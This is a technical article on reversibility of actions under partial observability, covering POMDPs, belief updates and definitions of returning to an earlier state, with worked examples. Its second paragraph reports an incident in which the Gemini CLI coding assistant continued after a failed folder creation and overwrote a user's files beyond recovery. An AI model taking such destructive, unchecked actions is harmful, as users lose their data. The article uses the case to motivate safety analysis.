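# Reversibility over belief states in partially observed decision problems

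## Hidden states, beliefs and undoing an action

In planning theory and machine learning, an action is reversible if the agent that took it can return to its earlier state. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in sequence, such as a robot, a planning program or a language model with access to a computer. Most of the theory assumes that the agent can see the state of its surroundings, but many agents cannot and must act on a belief, a probability distribution over the states they might be in. Their actions can change the world, the belief, or both, so there are at least two answers to whether an action can be undone.

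Whether an action can be undone may depend on a hidden fact, as in a July 2025 case on the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page. A product manager, Anuraag Gupta, reported that Google's coding assistant Gemini CLI had tried to create a folder and failed. The assistant carried on as if the folder existed, and its move commands overwrote all but one of the files. Attempts to revert the damage also failed. Moving a file into an existing folder is easy to undo, since a second move takes the file out again. If the folder does not exist, the same command may instead rename the file, so that each new file overwrites the last one. Before the first move, whether the action could be undone therefore depended on whether the folder existed, which the assistant had wrong and could have checked.

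### The decision problem

The standard model of sequential choice with a visible state is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability of ending in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for that action. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP it can be a table with one action for each state, because the agent always knows the current state.

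A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, keeps all of this, except that the agent cannot see the state. Instead, it receives an observation o after each action. The observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of o when action a has led to state s′. In the folder example, the hidden state includes whether the folder exists, and the observation is whatever the computer prints after the attempt to create it.

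A policy for a POMDP can use only what the agent has done and observed. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, call a policy observation-based if it chooses in the same way after any two histories with the same actions and observations. Most of the difficulty of undoing an action comes from this restriction, because the policy must choose in the same way in two situations that look alike to the agent, even if the action that leads back in one is wrong in the other.

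The model also has no separate category for actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, in general, every action both changes the world and gives the agent information. A robot that drives into a wall has moved and has also learned that it was in a dead end.

### The belief and its update

Kaelbling and colleagues' running example is a robot in an office building, with unreliable wheels and sensors that sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. The robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth. A single best guess would lose most of this information, so the robot keeps a belief b, which gives each state s a probability b(s).

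When the agent takes action a and then observes o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability that the action leads to s′, averaged over the possible starting states according to how likely the agent thought each one was. The factor O(s′, a, o) then increases the weight of states that make the observation likely, relative to the others. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

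The tiger problem, from the same article, is small enough to work by hand. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can open a door or listen. Listening gives the correct side 85% of the time. Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each door, listens, and hears the tiger on the left. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the sum in the formula equals the old belief. The products are 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for the left door and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for the right. Dividing each by their total, 0.5, gives a new belief of 0.85 for left and 0.15 for right. If the agent listens again and hears the tiger on the left, the same calculation gives 0.7225 ÷ 0.745, or about 0.97, for left.

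The agent needs the whole distribution because the best action can change while the most probable state stays the same. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. Suppose the agent has one action left and believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is behind the left door. Opening the right door is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so listening is better. If the probability is 0.97, opening the right door is worth about 6.7, and the agent should open it.

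### The belief MDP and the belief support

An agent that tracks its belief correctly doesn't need to remember its past actions and observations. The belief is a sufficient statistic, which means, as Kaelbling and colleagues explain, that further details of that history add no information about the current state. Hearing "left, right, left" gives the tiger agent a belief of 0.85, the same as hearing a single "left", and the two histories give identical predictions from then on. To track its belief correctly, an agent has to start from the right belief and know the true functions T and O. The Gemini CLI assistant, for example, did not meet these conditions.

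A POMDP can therefore be rewritten as an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, called the belief MDP. It has the same actions as the original problem, and its reward for an action is the average of R(s, a) under the belief. Each possible observation leads, with the probability of that observation, to the new belief given by the update formula. From the belief 0.5, listening leads to 0.85 or 0.15 with equal probability. From 0.85, it leads to 0.97 with probability 0.745 and back to 0.5 with probability 0.255. The agent always knows its own belief, so nothing in the belief MDP is hidden. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, a tutorial for control theorists, say that any POMDP can be reduced this way. They add that an optimal policy can rely on the belief alone in problems with a finite horizon and in a large class of problems that run forever with discounted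 costs.

The drawback of using beliefs as states is that there are infinitely many of them, even with two hidden states, where a belief is a number between 0 and 1. The tiger agent can reach infinitely many of these beliefs just by listening. If it has heard "left" n more times than "right", its belief that the tiger is behind the left door is 1 ÷ (1 + (3/17)ⁿ), which takes a different value for every n and never reaches 1.

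Some questions can be answered using only the support of a belief, which is the set of hidden states to which it gives positive probability. A world with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports, so two states give three and ten states give 1,023. Junges and colleagues use the fact that the support is enough to determine whether the agent can reach a given set of states with probability one. A policy's chance of success from a belief is the average of its chances from the individual states, weighted by b(s), and an average of probabilities equals one only if every term with positive weight equals one. A state with probability 0.001 can therefore rule out certain success just as a state with probability 0.9 can. If the requirement is weaker, such as success with probability 0.95, the support is too coarse because the sizes of the probabilities matter.

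In the tiger problem, listening never changes the support of the agent's belief. However often the agent hears the tiger on the left, the tiger could still be behind the right-hand door. An infallible observation would reduce the support to a single state.

### Undoing an action when the state is visible

Reversibility is fairly simple to define when the state is visible. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the reachability of a state y from a state x as the highest probability, over all policies, of getting from x to y. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) applies the same idea to a single action. It defines the degree of reversibility of action a in state s as the highest probability, over all policies, of being in s again at some time after taking a. The action is reversible if its degree is 1 and irreversible if it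 is 0. A stricter version counts only returns within K steps.

The definition needs a degree because outcomes are random. If an action leaves a vase standing nine times in ten and otherwise breaks it for good, a plain yes or no misdescribes it. Putting the two definitions together gives

degree of reversibility of a in s = Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) × R(s′; s)

where R(s′; s) now stands for the reachability of s from s′. In the vase case, with a sure way back from the good outcome, the degree is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The formula lets the agent use the best way back for each outcome separately. It may do so because it sees which outcome occurred before it has to choose.

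Planning researchers often work without probabilities and distinguish possible return from guaranteed return. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines an action as weakly reversible if every outcome leaves at least one path back that may succeed. The action is strongly reversible if some policy is sure to get back eventually, provided that an action repeated forever keeps producing each of its possible outcomes. The paper's example is a shopping agent that has placed an order and wants to return to a full cart. If the order has not shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item and adds it to the cart, at a cost of 3. If it has shipped, the agent must first send the item back, and the minimum recovery cost is 12. Adding the item can also fail, which sends the agent back to searching. The order is therefore reversible with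 probability one, but the way back can be so long that no finite budget covers the worst case.

Even when the state is fully observed, whether an action is reversible depends on which states count as the same. Krakovna and colleagues describe a grid world in which an agent pushes a box aside. The agent can push the box back, but it then stands on the other side of the box. Because it cannot return to the exact starting state, a strict test treats the push as irreversible. They also note that irreversible actions are not always bad, since making an omelette requires breaking eggs.

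### Why safe exploration needs a way back

Reversibility matters most to an agent that is still learning. Such an agent has to try actions whose effects it does not know, and the usual mathematical guarantees for such exploration assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, informally describe an ergodic world as one in which "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", but object that most physical systems are not ergodic. For example, a helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot repair itself, and a careful skier stays out of a valley with no lift.

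Their remedy is to allow only safe exploration policies. A policy is safe at level δ if, when exploration stops, some return policy brings the agent back to its home state with probability at least δ. The person running the experiment chooses δ. Requiring δ = 1 would rule out nearly every policy, because some unlucky sequence of events can almost always break the machine.

Small risks add up if nobody resets the agent. Suppose each step carries a 0.1% chance of an irreversible accident. The chance of avoiding one is about 37% over 1,000 steps and about 0.005% over 10,000. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) measured the effect in *REVERSAL-BENCH* with a simulated robot arm that learned to move objects on a table without resets. As they brought the target positions closer to the table's edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. They then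 added a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table just as often, but no run ended with the object permanently out of reach. The comparison is strong because the shelf changed little except whether the arm could recover.

### What "back" could mean when the state is hidden

Moldovan and Abbeel consider an agent that sees its state but is unsure how its world works. They describe two possible worlds, each with probability one half. In both, the agent can go from a start state to a state B, but the way back runs through U in one world and through L in the other. So even though the agent sees its state, it can be certain that a way back exists without knowing which way it is. Moldovan and Abbeel call the step to B intuitively unsafe, so their definition requires one return policy for all the worlds the agent considers possible.

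The example carries over directly to POMDPs. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) note in *Decision-making under uncertainty* that a finite set of possible MDPs becomes a single POMDP when the hidden state includes which MDP is the real one. The agent at B then no longer sees everything that determines its best way back. The formula for a visible state overstates how well the agent can return, because it picks the best route for each outcome separately.

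Beliefs make it less clear what undoing an action means. When the tiger agent listens, the tiger stays where it is, so there is nothing to undo in the world. But the agent's belief moves from 0.5 to 0.85, and since the belief MDP is an MDP with visible states, we can ask whether some policy leads back to 0.5. Now suppose an agent flips a switch it cannot see, after starting with even odds on whether the switch was up or down. Its belief stays the same, but the switch has moved. Undoing an action could therefore mean restoring the hidden state, knowing that the state has been restored, returning to the earlier belief, or only regaining prospects as good as the earlier ones.

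## Five definitions of reversibility for an agent that cannot see the state

Restoring the hidden state can mean two things, because the actions that restore it may depend on something the agent cannot see. That makes five definitions. Planning researchers have published definitions close to four of them, mostly for problems without probabilities. Belief return has no close published counterpart and applies the visible-state definition to the belief MDP. The five names are not standard, and the proofs below are short derivations, not published theorems.

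### The state to be restored is unknown too

Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2007) wrote in *On Reversing Actions* that reversing an action differs from ordinary planning because the state to return to is in general unknown. An agent that wants to restore a hidden state may never have seen it.

A coin lies in a closed box, and the agent assigns probability one half to each face. The agent can peek, which shows the face without moving the coin. It can also shake the box without looking, which makes either face equally likely, or turn the coin over by feel without learning which side is up. If it shakes the box, turns the coin, or does nothing, its belief stays at one half. The belief contains everything the agent needs to predict what comes next, but not whether the coin shows the same face as before.

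The agent therefore has to track a joint belief j(x, y), the probability that the original state was x and the current state is y. After the action a and the observation o, it is

j(x, y) = O(y, a, o) × T(x, a, y) × b(x) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

After a further action c and observation o′, the update is the usual one, with x carried along unchanged:

j′(x, y′) = O(y′, c, o′) × Σᵧ T(y, c, y′) j(x, y) ÷ Pr(o′ | c, j)

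Adding up j(x, y) over all x gives back the ordinary belief about the current state. For the coin, the joint belief separates cases that the ordinary belief runs together:

| What the agent did | Heads, still heads | Heads, now tails | Tails, now heads | Tails, still tails | Belief in heads now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Peeked and saw heads | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
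| Shook the box blindly | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Turned the coin blindly | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The number of states is a larger problem, since ten states make 100 pairs. The construction itself is familiar. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a standard way to handle an MDP with unknown parameters, treating it as a POMDP whose hidden state pairs the physical state with the unknown parameter. Like that parameter, the original state x is a hidden fact that no later action can change.

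### The definitions

The definitions below use a fixed belief b, action a, probability level p and horizon of K steps, where K may be infinite. As before, a policy is observation-based if it uses only what the agent has done and observed. "At some time" means within K steps after a, including immediately after it.

- State-by-state return: for every state x with b(x) > 0 there is a policy, which may see the hidden state, such that if the original state was x, the state is x again at some time with probability at least p.
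- Single-policy return: there is one observation-based policy such that, for every x with b(x) > 0, if the original state was x, the state is x again at some time with probability at least p.
- Known return: there is one observation-based policy such that, for every x with b(x) > 0, if the original state was x, then with probability at least p the joint belief at some time puts all its weight on equal pairs, those with x = y.
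- Belief return: there is an observation-based policy under which, with probability at least p, the agent's belief is at some time b again. The return may be exact, within a distance ε of b, or only to a belief with the same support as b.
- Value return: there is an observation-based policy under which, with probability at least p, the agent at some time holds a belief b′ with V\*(b′) ≥ V\*(b). V\* is the highest expected sum of future rewards that any policy can achieve from a belief, with later rewards discounted.

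State-by-state return requires only that the degree of reversibility, as defined for the visible case, be at least p in every state the agent considers possible. It describes what the agent could do if it were shown the state.

The three definitions about the hidden state require success from each possible x separately. Moldovan and Abbeel instead average the probability of success over the possible worlds, so a return policy that always fails in a world of probability 0.05 can still meet a safety level of 0.95. The two versions agree when p = 1, and for smaller p the choice between them depends on whether a small chance of being in a hopeless state is acceptable.

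### What implies what

Known return implies single-policy return at the same level p. Suppose a policy achieves known return. Whenever it produces a history after which the joint belief has all its weight on equal pairs, the current state equals the original one with probability one. The policy therefore returns from each x with probability at least p.

Single-policy return in turn implies state-by-state return. An agent that sees the state can still follow an observation-based policy by drawing observations at random from O and acting only on those. Its best chance of returning is therefore at least p from every x.

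Neither converse holds. Moldovan and Abbeel's two worlds, where the way back is through U in one and L in the other, show that state-by-state return can hold when the agent has no single policy to rely on. The coin example shows that single-policy return can hold without known return. Suppose the agent shakes the box and then keeps shaking without looking. The probability that the coin has shown its original face after at least one of K shakes is 1 − (1/2)ᴷ, which is above 0.99 for seven shakes and tends to one. So single-policy return holds with p = 1 if there is no limit on the number of shakes. Known return does not hold at any positive level, because the joint belief stays at one quarter for every pair.

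This definition counts any visit to the original state as a return, even if the agent cannot tell at which shake to stop. The definitions for visible states also count visits, but an agent that sees it is back can stop there. When the state is hidden, the difference between visiting the original state and stopping there matters a great deal. If the policy must stop, and the state must equal the original at that moment with probability one, then almost every history at which it stops must have all its joint weight on equal pairs, which is known return. So with p = 1, returning and stopping there is the same as known return, at least for an agent that updates its joint belief correctly.

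When p is below 1, the two definitions differ again. If an action turns the coin over unseen one time in ten, and the agent does nothing more, the original face is showing with probability 0.9, but the agent never knows whether it is. Known return is also a strict standard for agents with noisy sensors, which may never rule out the last unequal pair. A practical version would require, say, 99% of the joint weight to be on equal pairs. It would then need one threshold for how sure the agent must be and another for how often it must become that sure.

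Some actions make known return impossible, whatever the agent does next. Suppose two different original states, x₁ and x₂, can both lead to the same current state y with the same observation. Everything after that depends only on y and the agent's actions, so no later observation can help distinguish x₁ from x₂. The joint belief will therefore pair any state reached from y with both x₁ and x₂. That state can equal at most one of them, so the agent cannot know it has returned. A command that writes a file without checking whether one of that name exists has this effect, because "no file" and "some old file" both become "new file".

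The agent can prevent this by peeking before it shakes the box. If it sees heads, it knows the original state, and after shaking it can peek and reshake until heads comes up again. This achieves known return with p = 1. If the agent starts from a belief of one half, the same shake allows no known return. Reversibility in this setting therefore depends on both the action and the agent's belief, and an agent can sometimes make an action reversible by looking first.

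### The belief and the coin come apart

Belief return is independent of the other three definitions. Two versions of the box show that it can fail when they all hold and hold when they all fail.

Suppose first that the coin is glued down, so the agent can peek at it but nothing can move it. As soon as the agent looks, the joint belief has all its weight on one equal pair. Known return therefore holds at once with p = 1, and with it single-policy and state-by-state return. But the belief has gone from one half to certainty, and no later observation can change it, so belief return fails at every positive level p. The same-support variant also fails, because one of the two faces has dropped out of the support.

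Now suppose the coin is loose, and the agent takes a single action that shakes the box blindly and locks it for good. The agent's belief is one half before and after, so exact belief return holds immediately. But the coin shows its original face with probability one half, and the lock prevents any later correction. State-by-state return therefore fails for every p above one half, as do the two stronger definitions. If the action instead turns the coin over blindly before locking the box, the belief is still unchanged, but the coin is certain to show the opposite face, so state-by-state return fails for every p above zero.

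After peeking into an unlocked box with a loose coin, the agent can have either known return or exact belief return, but not both. Right after the peek, the coin is still in its original state and the agent knows it. If the agent then shakes the box without looking, its belief about the coin returns to one half, but the coin may no longer be in its original state. More generally, when the joint belief puts all its weight on pairs in which the original and current states are equal, the agent's belief about the current state is also its belief about the original state. Known return and exact belief return can then hold together only if the agent's observations, taken together, leave its belief about the original state unchanged.

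*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents built on language models, makes a similar split between the agent's context, meaning the text it works from, and what the agent has changed outside it. According to the paper, the context is always easy to roll back by cutting the recent text. A POMDP has no such operation. The agent remembers everything, so belief return depends on whether further actions and observations can restore the old belief.

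Value return follows from exact belief return, since equal beliefs have equal values, but it doesn't follow from known return. Suppose the agent will receive 10 if the glued coin shows heads and nothing otherwise. Before the peek, its belief has value 5. If it peeks and sees tails, the value drops to 0, although nothing in the box has changed, so value return after this peek holds only up to p = 1/2. The definition therefore does not distinguish bad news from damage. Comparing V\*(b) with the average of V\*(b′) over the possible observations would remove this effect, because that average is still 5.

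### Weak, strong and uniform reversibility in planning

Planning research calls state-by-state return reversibility and single-policy return uniform reversibility. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) introduced uniform reversibility for an action that one reverse plan undoes regardless of the state in which the agent took it. The two definitions in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) differ only in the order of the quantifiers. An action is reversible on a set of states if, for each state, some sequence of actions leads back to it, and uniformly reversible if the same sequence works for every state. For example, loading a package onto a truck is uniformly reversible because unloading it works wherever the truck is. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) extended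 both notions from single actions to templates such as "load any package onto any truck".

*Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) allows actions with several possible outcomes and replaces the fixed sequence with a policy. In its example, an agent airs a room by opening the door and the window. Closing the window in the draught may break it, and no action can repair it, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. If the window can be closed safely once the door is shut, airing the room is strongly reversible, even though the door may not close on the first attempt, because the agent can keep trying.

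Strong reversibility corresponds to p = 1 with no limit on the number of steps, provided that every listed outcome has a positive probability each time. Weak reversibility is harder to place on the scale, because it requires a possible way back from every outcome but sets no minimum chance of success. "Weakly reversible" therefore does not mean "probably reversible". The action that the vase survives nine times in ten is reversible to degree 0.9 but is not even weakly reversible, because there is no way back from the broken vase. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of being undone from each of its outcomes is weakly reversible.

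Uniform reversibility is closely related to single-policy return but differs from it, as Med and colleagues' coin toss illustrates. The agent can see the coin, so it can restore heads by tossing until heads comes up, and likewise for tails. The toss is therefore strongly reversible from either state, yet Med and colleagues show that no single policy reverses it from both. Their policies depend only on the current state and must stop in the original one, so the same policy would have to stop at heads in one case and at tails in the other. A POMDP policy can use memory, but the agent may never have seen the original face. It could toss until both faces have appeared, which satisfies single-policy return with p = 1, but it would still not know which face to stop on.

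*Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) explains that a uniform policy cannot guarantee a return when two starting states can merge into one, because the shared state does not determine which one to restore. Canonaco and colleagues turn a related result into a quick check. If every variable has at least two possible values and an action changes a variable that its precondition does not mention, no single policy is guaranteed to reverse the action from every state, whatever the budget. The check flags the file-writing command above, which changes a file's contents without first requiring that they be known.

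The nearest source for known return is *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016). To check whether an action can be undone, its method adds markers for what was true before the action, and accepts a plan only if the earlier values are known to be restored at the end. Tracking these markers alongside the current state amounts to a joint belief without the probabilities. Value return is modeled on a property the same paper calls rectifiability, which means that the agent can always get back to a state in which everything that was true before is true again, possibly along with other facts. For example, rewinding a film can't be undone, because no action makes the film un-rewound. But the only fact it makes false is that the counter reads zero, and the agent can reset the counter. Rectifiability counts a state with additional true facts as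 at least as good, which is right if no goal or precondition requires a fact to be false. Value return compares expected rewards instead of facts.

### Distance, horizon and probability level

Exact belief return is often too strict, since a change in belief from 0.5 to 0.5001 doesn't matter to most decisions. The simplest distance between two beliefs is the ℓ₁ distance, which sums the absolute differences between their probabilities over all states. *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (2021) uses this distance to bound how fast the optimal value can change as the belief changes. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) extends such a bound to problems where the reward depends on the belief itself. Under such a bound, a belief return within ε is also an approximate value return.

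For ordinary rewards, the bound follows from averaging over states. Under a fixed observation-based policy, the expected discounted reward from a belief is the average of the expected discounted rewards from the individual states, weighted by their probabilities. If the reward at each step lies between Rmin and Rmax and the discount factor is γ, the expected discounted rewards from the states lie within a range of width W = (Rmax − Rmin) ÷ (1 − γ). Two beliefs at ℓ₁ distance ε therefore differ in expected discounted reward by at most εW/2 under any such policy. The same bound holds for their optimal values, but it can be weak. In the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.95, W is 110 ÷ 0.05 = 2,200, so the bound for two beliefs at distance 0.01 is 11, which is more than the reward for opening the safe door.

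The ℓ₁ distance also ignores how different the states are. If all of a robot's belief shifts from one floor tile to another, the distance is the same whether the new tile is adjacent or across the room. Where nearby states call for similar actions, a distance that accounts for how far the probability has moved would be better.

The same-support variant preserves whatever the agent could achieve with probability one, by the argument about averages that Junges and colleagues rely on, but it ignores distance. Beliefs that give heads probability 0.01 and 0.99 have the same support but are almost as far apart as possible. Beliefs of 0.99 and 1 are close together, but only the second lets the agent bet on heads without risk. A writer who claims that an agent "can return to its earlier belief" should therefore say which variant they mean.

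The horizon can also change the answer. Consider a tiger agent that starts with belief 0.5, listens once, and can then only keep listening. Its belief returns to exactly 0.5 after one more report with probability 0.255, and within three more with probability about 0.288. With no limit on the number of reports, the probability depends on whether the first report was right. If it was, which has probability 0.85, later reports cancel it with probability 3/17. If it was wrong, they eventually cancel it with probability 1. The total probability of return is therefore 0.85 × 3/17 + 0.15 = 0.3, so exact belief return holds for this agent at level 0.3 but no higher, even with unlimited time.

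When the agent can see the state, *Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates the probability of return within K steps by setting a deadline for each visited state and recording whether the agent returns in time. This measures how often the agent returns under its current behaviour, which can be far less often than it would under the best return policy. Canonaco and colleagues, who budget costs instead of counting steps, certified that 889 actions in their planning benchmarks could each be reversed with certainty by a single policy. For 383 of these they found a policy with a finite worst-case cost, and for the other 506 they found only policies that might have to repeat a loop any number of times. That split depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since 504 of the 506 came from one of the 20 domains. The search also left out some policies that might have had a finite worst-case cost. Still,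 the shopping agent's order is not the only action with a sure but unbounded way back.

Setting p = 1 also leaves it unclear whether a single policy must succeed with probability one or whether it is enough for policies to get arbitrarily close. Suppose the agent must leave a room by one of two doors, where one leads back and the other closes permanently behind it. The agent can listen first, with the same 85% reliability as in the tiger problem. If it waits until one side is ahead by four reports, it chooses correctly with probability about 0.999, and it can get as close to one as it likes by waiting for a longer lead. No policy reaches exactly one, because every finite run of reports could be misleading. Such a return is limit-sure. Shaking the coin blindly forever gives an almost-sure return, because that one policy succeeds with probability one. The room is therefore irreversible if the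 definition requires exactly p = 1, but reversible if 0.999 is enough.

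## Constructed examples: a way back exists but the agent does not know it

Moldovan and Abbeel describe two worlds in which the agent can return from B, through U in one and through L in the other. Their safety condition rejects the step to B. They also discuss a condition that looks almost the same but accepts the step, because it lets the agent choose its way back as if it knew which world it was in.

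### Choosing the way back before or after knowing the world

Let P be the world's true transition function and β the agent's belief about it. The agent follows an outbound policy πₒ until a recall time T, when someone ends the experiment, and then switches to a return policy πᵣ. Write H(P, πₒ, πᵣ) for the probability that it reaches its home state at least once after the switch. In this notation, Moldovan and Abbeel count πₒ as safe at level δ if

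there is a πᵣ with Eᵦ(H(P, πₒ, πᵣ)) ≥ δ

where Eᵦ is the average over the possible worlds, weighted by the belief. The condition they reject is

Prᵦ(there is a πᵣ with H(P, πₒ, πᵣ) = 1) ≥ δ

where Prᵦ is the probability under the same belief.

Suppose the recall comes when the agent is at B. The rejected condition lets the return policy depend on P. Each of the two worlds has a return policy that is certain to work, so the probability on the left is 1, and the step to B passes even at δ = 1. Moldovan and Abbeel's own condition requires a single return policy for both worlds. If that policy goes through U with probability q and a wrong turn cannot be undone, H is q in one world and 1 − q in the other. The average is 0.5 for any q, so the step fails for every δ above 0.5.

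Moldovan and Abbeel present the rejected condition as weaker than their own, which is true at δ = 1. At lower values of δ, neither condition implies the other. If a policy returns with probability 0.9 in every world, their condition holds at δ = 0.9, but the rejected one may not, because it counts only worlds where some policy is certain to return. The rejected condition is therefore too strict when a return can fail by chance, in addition to being too lenient when the agent does not know the way back.

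### What the return policy may use

An agent might find out on its way which world it is in. Moldovan and Abbeel write a policy as a probability for each action in each state, so a return policy can randomize but has no memory. If we read this definition literally, the policy can use an observation only if the current state records it. For example, it can follow a signpost at B if the sign's text is part of the state, but it can't use a sign the agent read earlier if the state at B doesn't include what the agent read.

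Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm is less rigid, since it updates the belief and computes a new return policy after every step. In an earlier workshop version, they call a move safe if some policy is guaranteed to bring the agent back "based only on the currently known height map". A move that is unsafe now can become safe once the agent has seen more of the map. The agent can use what it has already learned to judge a move, but it can't count on what it would learn afterwards. This rules out walking to a lookout from which the way home would be obvious. Single-policy return allows that walk, because its policy may use everything the agent observes along the way.

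### Safe states and average worlds

Moldovan and Abbeel reject two other definitions of safety. One labels individual states and actions as safe and restricts the agent to those. In their counterexample, two policies take the same first action and both use a state B. One policy then alternates between two actions and is safe at level 0.8. The other repeats a third action forever and is certain to end in a state it cannot leave, because each repetition adds a small risk of being trapped. No label on B or on the first action fits both policies.

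The other definition would replace the possible worlds with their average. Suppose a gate is either permanently open or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the average world, the gate opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get through eventually. But there is a 50% chance that the real gate is locked, in which case no number of attempts will help. An agent that updates its belief avoids this mistake, because after one failed attempt it knows that the gate is locked. In Moldovan and Abbeel's simulations of a Mars rover, a safety constraint based on the average world did no better than having no constraint.

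### Two levers

In a slightly different example, we can measure how much the agent loses by not knowing the way back. A machine has a left and a right lever, and its hidden wiring is type L or type R with equal probability. The agent takes an action that stops the machine. The lever that matches the wiring restarts it, and the other lever destroys it. The agent can see whether the machine is running.

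State-by-state return holds at level 1 because one correct pull is enough in each state. Canonaco and colleagues describe this kind of return as a family of policies, one for each state in which the agent might have acted. Here the policies are "pull left" for L and "pull right" for R, and the agent doesn't know which one to use.

Suppose a single policy pulls the left lever with probability q. It succeeds with probability q if the wiring is L and 1 − q if it is R. The smaller of these is at most 0.5, and a fair coin toss achieves 0.5 in both cases, so single-policy return holds at level 0.5 and no higher. Averaged over the two wirings, every policy that pulls a lever succeeds with probability 0.5, including one that always pulls left and so never succeeds if the wiring is R.

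An agent that checked for weak reversibility, even in its uniform version, would not detect this danger. Med and colleagues allow a policy to list several actions for the same state, so "pull either lever" counts as a weak reverse policy for both wirings.

The agent now has a test that reports the wiring correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Following one report restores the machine with probability 0.9, and following the majority of three raises this to 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. Two reports are no better than one. Both are correct with probability 0.81, and they disagree with probability 0.18, in which case the agent has to guess, so the total is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9. The agent can do better by using the reports so far to decide when to stop testing.

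| Rule | Average number of tests | Probability of return |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0 | 0.5 |
| Follow one report | 1 | 0.9 |
| Follow the majority of three | 3 | 0.972 |
| Follow the majority of five | 5 | 0.991 |
| Test until one side leads by two reports | 2.4 | 0.988 |
| Test until one side leads by three reports | 3.7 | 0.999 |

An agent needs memory to raise its success rate above 0.9. Suppose the state records only the latest report. A return policy of Moldovan and Abbeel's kind can then repeat the test any number of times, but it cannot count the reports. It always acts on a single report, so its success rate stays at 0.9.

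Independent errors matter just as much. Suppose instead that, with probability 0.1, someone has swapped the tester's labels, so it is either always right or always wrong. The first report is still correct with probability 0.9, but every later report repeats it, so more testing cannot raise the chance of return above 0.9.

### Almost-sure and limit-sure return

If the errors are independent, return is limit-sure but not almost-sure, as in the room with two doors. A policy that might pull a lever has some chance of pulling it after a misleading series of reports, and a policy that never pulls one never restarts the machine. Limit-sure return allows a different policy for each required probability of return, much as state-by-state return allows a different policy for each state.

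Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, describe an agent that receives no useful observations and can either wait or commit. Waiting eventually moves it from an initial state to a second one, but it cannot see when this happens. Committing reaches the target from the second state but leads to a dead end from the initial state. If each wait moves the agent with probability one half, committing after n waits succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which is above 0.999 for ten waits. An agent without memory can instead commit with a small probability ε at every step. It succeeds with probability (1 − ε) ÷ (1 + ε), or about 0.98 for ε = 0.01.

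As ε goes to zero, these policies approach one that waits forever and never reaches the target. Similarly, in the lever example, an agent that demands certainty keeps testing and leaves the machine stopped. If each test reduces the reward, the agent should stop testing well before it is certain. Suppose a running machine is worth 100, a destroyed one is worth 0, and each test subtracts 1. Stopping at a lead of two then yields about 96.3 on average, and stopping at a lead of three yields about 96.1, so the agent does best to stop at two and accept a 1.2% risk of destroying the machine.

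Asadi and colleagues note that almost-sure and limit-sure coincide when the agent can see the state. Their models have finitely many states, so this result does not carry over to the belief MDP of the two levers, where the agent always sees its own belief but there are infinitely many belief states. In that MDP, the agent can move toward certainty forever without reaching it.

The distinction also disappears if the agent only has to avoid something. *Revelations* (2024) shows that if policies can keep a POMDP out of a set of bad states with probability arbitrarily close to one, then some policy does so with probability exactly one. In the lever example, that policy is to leave both levers alone. An agent told only to avoid destroying the machine can therefore comply without ever restarting it. The paper also notes that an algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches a target with probability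 one, but that no algorithm can decide in general whether policies can reach it with probability arbitrarily close to one.

### When the wrong lever is harmless

Suppose now that the wrong lever does nothing. The agent pulls the left lever. If the machine stays stopped, the agent knows that the right lever is the correct one and pulls it. Under either wiring, the machine starts after at most two pulls and the agent sees it running, so known return holds with p = 1.

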